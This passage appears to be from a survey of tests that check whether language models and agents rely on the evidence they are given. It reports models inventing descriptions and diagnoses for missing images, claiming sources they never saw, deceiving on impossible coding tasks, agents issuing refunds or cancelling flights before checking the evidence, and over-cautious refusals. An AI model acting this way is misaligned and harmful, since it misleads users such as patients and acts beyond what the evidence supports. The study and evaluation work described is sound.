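Edited models can also fail a simpler test of meaning, which is whether their answers change when "not" is added to a prompt. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to state that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still tended to answer "English". On one dataset, Llama 3 8B edited with a method called MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% of the time after "is not". The model described earlier failed in a similar way when it kept treating a date as support after researchers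 changed "won" to "did not win".

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they describe this as a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, MEMIT's rate after "is not" was only 6.2%. A fair comparison would also test negated sentences about facts that models learned in ordinary training, since a model may ignore "not" there too. Their other test is harder to dismiss. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time, but when asked whether the corresponding statement was true or false, it answered correctly only 37.3% of the time.

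According to *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026), a long series of edits to models' stored facts changed how the models weighed documents about facts that nobody had edited. Testers should therefore be cautious about using an edited model to study how models handle evidence.

### One claim under all three controls

Suppose a model reads this invented entry in a town archive: "Work on the Marrow Street Library began in 1921, and the library opened in 1924." When asked for the opening year, it answers 1924. It may have understood the sentence, or it may always copy the last year in the entry.

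For the meaning tests, the tester writes three new versions. A paraphrase says that builders started on the library in 1921 and it admitted its first readers in 1924. A value edit changes the opening year to 1926. A relation edit keeps both years but switches their roles: "The Marrow Street Library opened in 1921, and work on an extension began in 1924."

For the matched messages, the tester returns to the original entry and the model's first answer. A tool then sends a single letter. The prompt has defined each letter to mean that the archive confirmed the entry, withdrew it as unreliable, or could not be reached. The letters' meanings rotate between questions. Finally, the tester adds that a flood closed the library in 1954 and asks how old the library was then.

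| Test | Right response | Simple copier | Copier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1924 | 1924 | Pass |
| Value edit | 1926 | 1926 | Pass |
| Relation edit | 1921 | 1924 | Fail |
| Archive confirms the entry | Keep 1924 | Keep 1924 | Pass |
| Nobody could reach the archive | Keep 1924 | Keep 1924 | Pass |
| Archive withdraws the entry | Withdraw the claim | Keep 1924 | Fail |
| Age in 1954, original entry | 30 | 1924 | Fail |
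| Age in 1954, relation edit | 33 | 1924 | Fail |

The copier passes half of these tests, including the value edit, the kind of swap that most studies of knowledge conflict use. A better copier might copy the year that follows the word "opened". It would pass the relation edit but fail the paraphrase, which doesn't contain that word. A tester needs both the relation edit and the paraphrase because they detect different shortcuts. Neither copier could pass the withdrawal or the age questions, because the right responses aren't in the text.

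Keeping the claim when nobody could reach the archive is correct here because the original entry still supports it. In Bronder's experiment, nothing had supported the claim. Before scoring an empty message, a tester has to decide whether earlier evidence still supports the claim.

Tests of this kind fairly often use paraphrases and swapped values, but much more rarely use messages matched as closely as Bronder's. Bronder reviewed 20 closely related papers and found none that took unsupported claims a model had made on its own and followed them with both informative and empty responses. Reassigning what a signal means is also unusual, although it takes little work once the tester has written the prompts. Questions about consequences are more common in research on model editing than in tests with edited passages, where they would be at least as useful.

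Meng and colleagues, Bronder, and Feng and colleagues each used a different control and tested different models on different tasks. Their results can't be combined into a score for any one model, since a model that handles relation edits well may still fail to use a changed fact in a calculation. Applying all three controls to the same claims would show how often that happens.

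## Whether claims stop when the evidence is removed

When a tester changes 1931 to 1934 in the register entry for the fictional Varnholm Bridge, a model can pass by copying the new year. If the tester removes the entry, the model has no year to copy. If a user asks which year the attached register gives but forgot to attach it, the model should say the register is missing. A model that answers "1931" has recalled or guessed the year and presented it as something it read.

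Removal tests reward a model for declining to answer, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. A high abstention rate after evidence is removed means little unless the tester also measures how often the model declines when the evidence is present.

### Questions about missing images

Images suit this kind of test because many questions about an image can't be answered without seeing it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models with no image and no further instructions. The questions covered 20 categories in fields such as medicine, geography and art. The researchers call a response a *mirage* if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt or acknowledging that there is no image.

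GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also included the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Some of the descriptions gave specific number plates and expiry dates.

The invented medical findings were skewed toward illness. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any image. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer, with no sign in the reply that the photograph was missing.

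These results show that a question that presupposes an image can be enough to make a model describe one it was not given. They leave open whether models use the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models ignore them.

### What the benchmark scores show

The rest of the study is mostly evidence about benchmarks. The team ran four models on six well-known tests of visual understanding with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across the six tests and was highest on the medical ones.

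Part of that is chance, because on a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 50/80, or 62.5%, of its accuracy. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of such questions. Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model on every test, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On a yes-or-no test this would be true of almost any model, since guessing earns about 50% and images can add at most another 50 points.

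On two other tests, the team's own counts don't fit the claim. Each no-image figure below is the published number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

| Test | Model | No image | With image | With image, cleaned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
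| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 39.9 points from 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and by 36.7 points from 32.1% on MicroVQA. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest this model relied on images considerably more than the headline figures imply.

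The last column comes from B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. It left about a quarter of each test. The share deleted overstates how many questions can be worked out from their text alone, because a lucky guess also deletes a question. If three models guessed at random among MicroVQA's five options, B-Clean would delete about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), compared with the 77% it did delete. The remaining questions are also unrepresentative, since their wording may point toward a wrong answer. That would help explain why scores on the cleaned MicroVQA were close to the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

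They also trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large test of chest X-ray interpretation, with all the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the questions contain clues to their answers, but it doesn't show whether models with vision use the X-rays. Unlike the model, the radiologists hadn't practised on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source.

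Finally, the team told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests where they tried this. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as though it has an image, but not when it is told to guess. They didn't examine the mechanism, and the model may put less effort into a guess. Either way, test designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will miss some of them.

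### Blank images and wrong images

The models in that study date from 2025. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, 2026) tested ten open models with a more demanding design. They paired each question in turn with its correct image, a black rectangle, another image of the same kind (such as a different patient's X-ray) and an image from an unrelated field. Before any extra training, the models gave mirages in 45% to 88% of cases with a blank or wrong image.

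The paper offers an explanation based on how such models learn. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H measure uncertainty. Training rewards a model for predicting A, and the most that a model can lose by ignoring images is:

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question is "no" 90% of the time, and the image always settles it. The image then adds 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the two answers were equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains from using the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training doesn't penalise a model for answering without the right image.

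The second point has better experimental support. A training objective derived from the first point left the mirage rate near its original level when used alone. The rate fell to between 3% and 18% when the researchers added examples with blank and wrong images, paired with replies that pointed out the problem. Training on refusals in general didn't have this effect.

Blank images no longer caused mirages after this training. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind. People also found responses to these images hard to judge, with two annotators disagreeing about 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

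The drawback was that models sometimes declined to answer when the image was correct. Across four training runs of the same model that differed only in random seed, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A single run could therefore be very misleading about how much caution the method adds.

### Probing for answers that don't use the image

A model can also receive the right image and answer without using it. This isn't directly visible in the output, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for a sign of it in models' activations. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the with-image response "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the response without the image was that the model couldn't answer.

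To keep the probes from learning the topic of a question, the researchers had another model reword each question four times. They then kept pairs of rewordings that were about the same image but had different labels. On radiology questions, a linear probe classified single responses correctly 75% of the time in one model and 72% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 65% and 58%. Probes that used the difference between the two responses in a pair reached 97% and 96% on the radiology questions, but these probes need a matched pair, which isn't available for an ordinary answer.

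Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. In the other, it answers from the wording of the question without representing an image. They base this on the probes working best on radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't alter any activations to test it.

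The labels are a larger problem. If a radiologist guessed "no fracture" from the referral note and then confirmed it on the X-ray, both answers would be the same, and this method would label the second one mirage-like. The probes may therefore detect which questions a model would attempt without an image, rather than whether it used the image it had.

### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI tests its own models by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counting how often a model still attempts an answer. Related tests give the model a browsing tool that returns only errors, or a coding task that is impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content and broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives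 results for the versions of the next two models that reason before answering.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image, as first reported | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Missing image, strict answer format | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding deception | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

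Training seems to have worked very well for GPT-5, but the improvement on missing images didn't last. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate of answering anyway to prompts with strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such an instruction can't say that the image is missing, so its answer is poor evidence of deception. But even with a lenient format, GPT-5.2's rate fell only from 88.8% to 54%, still about 20 percentage points above that of GPT-5.1, whose rate hardly depended on the format.

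The rate for broken tools didn't change between these two models. If a single trait of caution controlled both behaviours, both rates should have changed. A model can apparently learn to report that one kind of evidence is missing and still invent another kind.

The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret, because the August card doesn't distinguish the two formats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores from different cards are generally not comparable, since the data and graders change. GPT-5.2 is also a year old, but a later result is in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context in health conversations when information might be missing.

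### When the page gives only part of the answer

Search systems often return a page that is relevant but too vague. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats. The answer in its database is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family, which rules out most diseases without identifying the right one.

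The researchers took 130 questions about drugs whose pages named the exact disease and edited each page in two ways. One edit replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned it. The models chose among five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". The wrong diseases came from the same family where possible, so knowing the family was little help. These are the rates at which the models declined:

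| Model | Sentences deleted | Only the family named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0% | 43.8% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 40.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.5% | 7.7% |

On average, the family name lowered the rate by 17.4 percentage points. In a repeat with questions about which species eat, infest or pollinate each other, naming only the broader group lowered it by 27.7 points. The edits change only the page, so this is good evidence that a partial answer makes these models less likely to detect that the full answer is missing.

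A separate comparison used pages that were already vague about the disease or didn't mention it. Rayeed and colleagues also asked each question without a page and measured the change, because some questions are harder than others. A page that didn't mention the disease or its family raised the models' rate of declining by 28.5 points, and a page that named only the family raised it by 14.7. The additional answers that models gave without a page were wrong slightly more often than right. So supplying a useless page and supplying no page are different tests. A useless page seems to act as a hint that the answer should have been there, and removing the page also removes that hint.

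The multiple-choice format may make the models look worse than they are. When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a vague page, but between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the disease's family. A family-level answer such as "hyperlipidemia" is incomplete, but the page supports it, and the multiple-choice version didn't offer it. The study used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how current assistants behave.

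### Agents that act before they check

An agent's equivalent of an unsupported claim is an unsupported action. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated tasks in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a charge, C2, that they say is a duplicate. Before issuing the refund, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and how much it was. Looking up another charge, C1, doesn't count, even if the amounts match.

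The benchmark counts evidence as *established* only if the task description or a tool result gave the agent the required fact about the right item before it acted. A program checks this from the record of the agent's actions. A correct refund therefore fails if the agent issued it without established evidence, much as Bronder's tests counted a claim as unsupported even when it was true by luck.

These are the results for two leading models, each using its own company's software for running agents:

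| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged a proposed action | 97.7% | 96.5% |
| Investigated, then rightly did nothing | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Gathered the evidence, then took one correct action | 60.3% | 52.7% |
| Completed a chain of dependent actions | 60.6% | 58.3% |
| Completed a branching set of actions | 65.9% | 64.4% |

Both models judged actions almost perfectly when they only had to say whether to allow, block or defer them. They did much worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. On tasks that called for a single action, 38.8% of Claude's attempts and 45.8% of GPT's came before the agent had established everything it needed. Once the evidence was complete, Claude's action was always correct and GPT's was correct 97.2% of the time.

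In tasks where the agent should do nothing, Claude stopped before finishing the required investigation 34.9% of the time, which accounts for nearly all its failures, and GPT did so 29.7% of the time. A test that checked only whether an agent had refrained from acting would have counted these runs as successes, even though the agents hadn't found out why doing nothing was right.

Lin and colleagues then removed evidence directly. They took 43 single-action tasks and made one decisive record unavailable. They ran this part only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, so it doesn't show how Claude or GPT would respond. The three agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than with the full record, but still acted in about half of the tasks. In two further versions, the record remained unavailable. One presented the relevant tool responses to the agent as a package, and in the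 other the person making the request said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. These are the numbers of tasks in which each agent acted:

| Version | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record withheld | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| Relevant tool responses packaged | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| Requester vouches for the record | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

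The requester's reassurance that the missing record didn't matter made all three agents much less likely to act. This is surprising, because a sycophantic agent should have accepted the requester's word. The message may have drawn the agents' attention to the specific record that was missing, or they may have distrusted the reassurance because their tools contradicted it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but a general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three agents.

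### When answering from memory is right

One objection to removal tests is that a model may know the answer without the evidence. If someone asks when the Varnholm Bridge opened and the register entry is missing, a model that learned the date from reliable articles can still help by giving it. Deswal's EviScope would mark this answer wrong, because it requires a model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer. That rule suits a law firm that wants answers only from its own files, but is a poor one for a general assistant.

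What matters is whether the question is about the world or about the missing document. In this example, the model's closed-book answer is 1931 and the register entry is missing:

| Response | "When did the bridge open?" | "Which year does the attached register give?" |
|---|---|---|
| "1931." | Acceptable | Wrong |
| "The register gives 1931." | Wrong | Wrong |
| "No register is attached. From memory, I think the bridge opened in 1931." | Best | Best |
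| "No register is attached, so I can't tell." | Too cautious | Acceptable |

The second response is wrong for both questions because it names a source that the model hasn't seen. The fault would remain even if the register did give 1931. A grader should therefore score the answer and its stated source separately. Most of the mirages that Asadi and colleagues recorded would fail on the source, since medical knowledge alone can't reveal what a particular X-ray shows.

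For questions about the world, the score should also depend on how reliable the model's memory is. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is better than declining only if p is above 0.75. The penalty could be larger for medical questions than for film trivia. The closed-book check shows whether the model declined questions it usually gets right or answered ones it usually gets wrong.

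### Missing evidence or general caution

A model that declines after a removal may be responding to the missing evidence, or it may decline easily whatever the evidence. Rayeed and colleagues instructed models to decline whenever a page named only a broad category. The rate of declining rose by 15.2 points on those pages, but it also rose by 14.0 points on pages that named neither the disease nor its family and by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease. The instruction mostly made the models more cautious, and it lowered their rate of correct answers by 6.3 points on the pages that contained the answer. A tester who looked only at the vague pages would have missed this and concluded that the instruction worked.

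Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's eyesight from their willingness to say "I see it", offers a measure:

d′ = z(rate of declining without the evidence) − z(rate of declining with it)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that declines 90% of the time without evidence and 10% with it has a d′ of about 2.6. If it declined 60% of the time with evidence, its d′ would be about 1.0, even though it would still decline 90% of the time without evidence.

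In the study's main comparison, Qwen2.5 7B declined on 83.8% of the pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family, and OLMo 2 declined on 45.0%. Qwen also declined on 24.5% of the pages that named the disease, compared with 7.5% for OLMo. The d′ values, which measure how well each model distinguished the two kinds of page, were about 1.7 for Qwen and 1.3 for OLMo, so much of the difference came from Qwen's greater tendency to decline on any page. When the page named only the family, the values fell to about 0.8 and 0.5, so both models had more trouble distinguishing these pages from ones that held the answer. All these values are rough because the three kinds of page went with different questions.

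Agents should be tested the same way. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a broken tool, so that the agent should act in one task and abstain in the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight, found they couldn't rebook it and only then declined to continue. A grader who read only the final message could have counted that as abstention.

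Paired tasks rule out blanket refusal, but a model might still react to something that only looks like a problem, such as an error message. A more decisive experiment would give the model several versions of each page. One would contain the fact, one would replace it with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and one would give only its broad category. A fourth would include both the fact and an alarming but harmless notice, such as a warning that the archive's website is down for repairs. A later message would then either restore the missing fact or, like Bronder's matched empty messages, add nothing useful in the same format.

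If the model abstains because evidence is missing, it should decline only when the fact is absent, identify that fact, and answer once it is supplied. If the model abstains because of general caution, it should also decline after the harmless notice, and it should either keep declining after the fact returns or start answering after any message. The tester would need to use questions the model can't answer from memory, because otherwise it might be reasonable for the model to answer without the fact.
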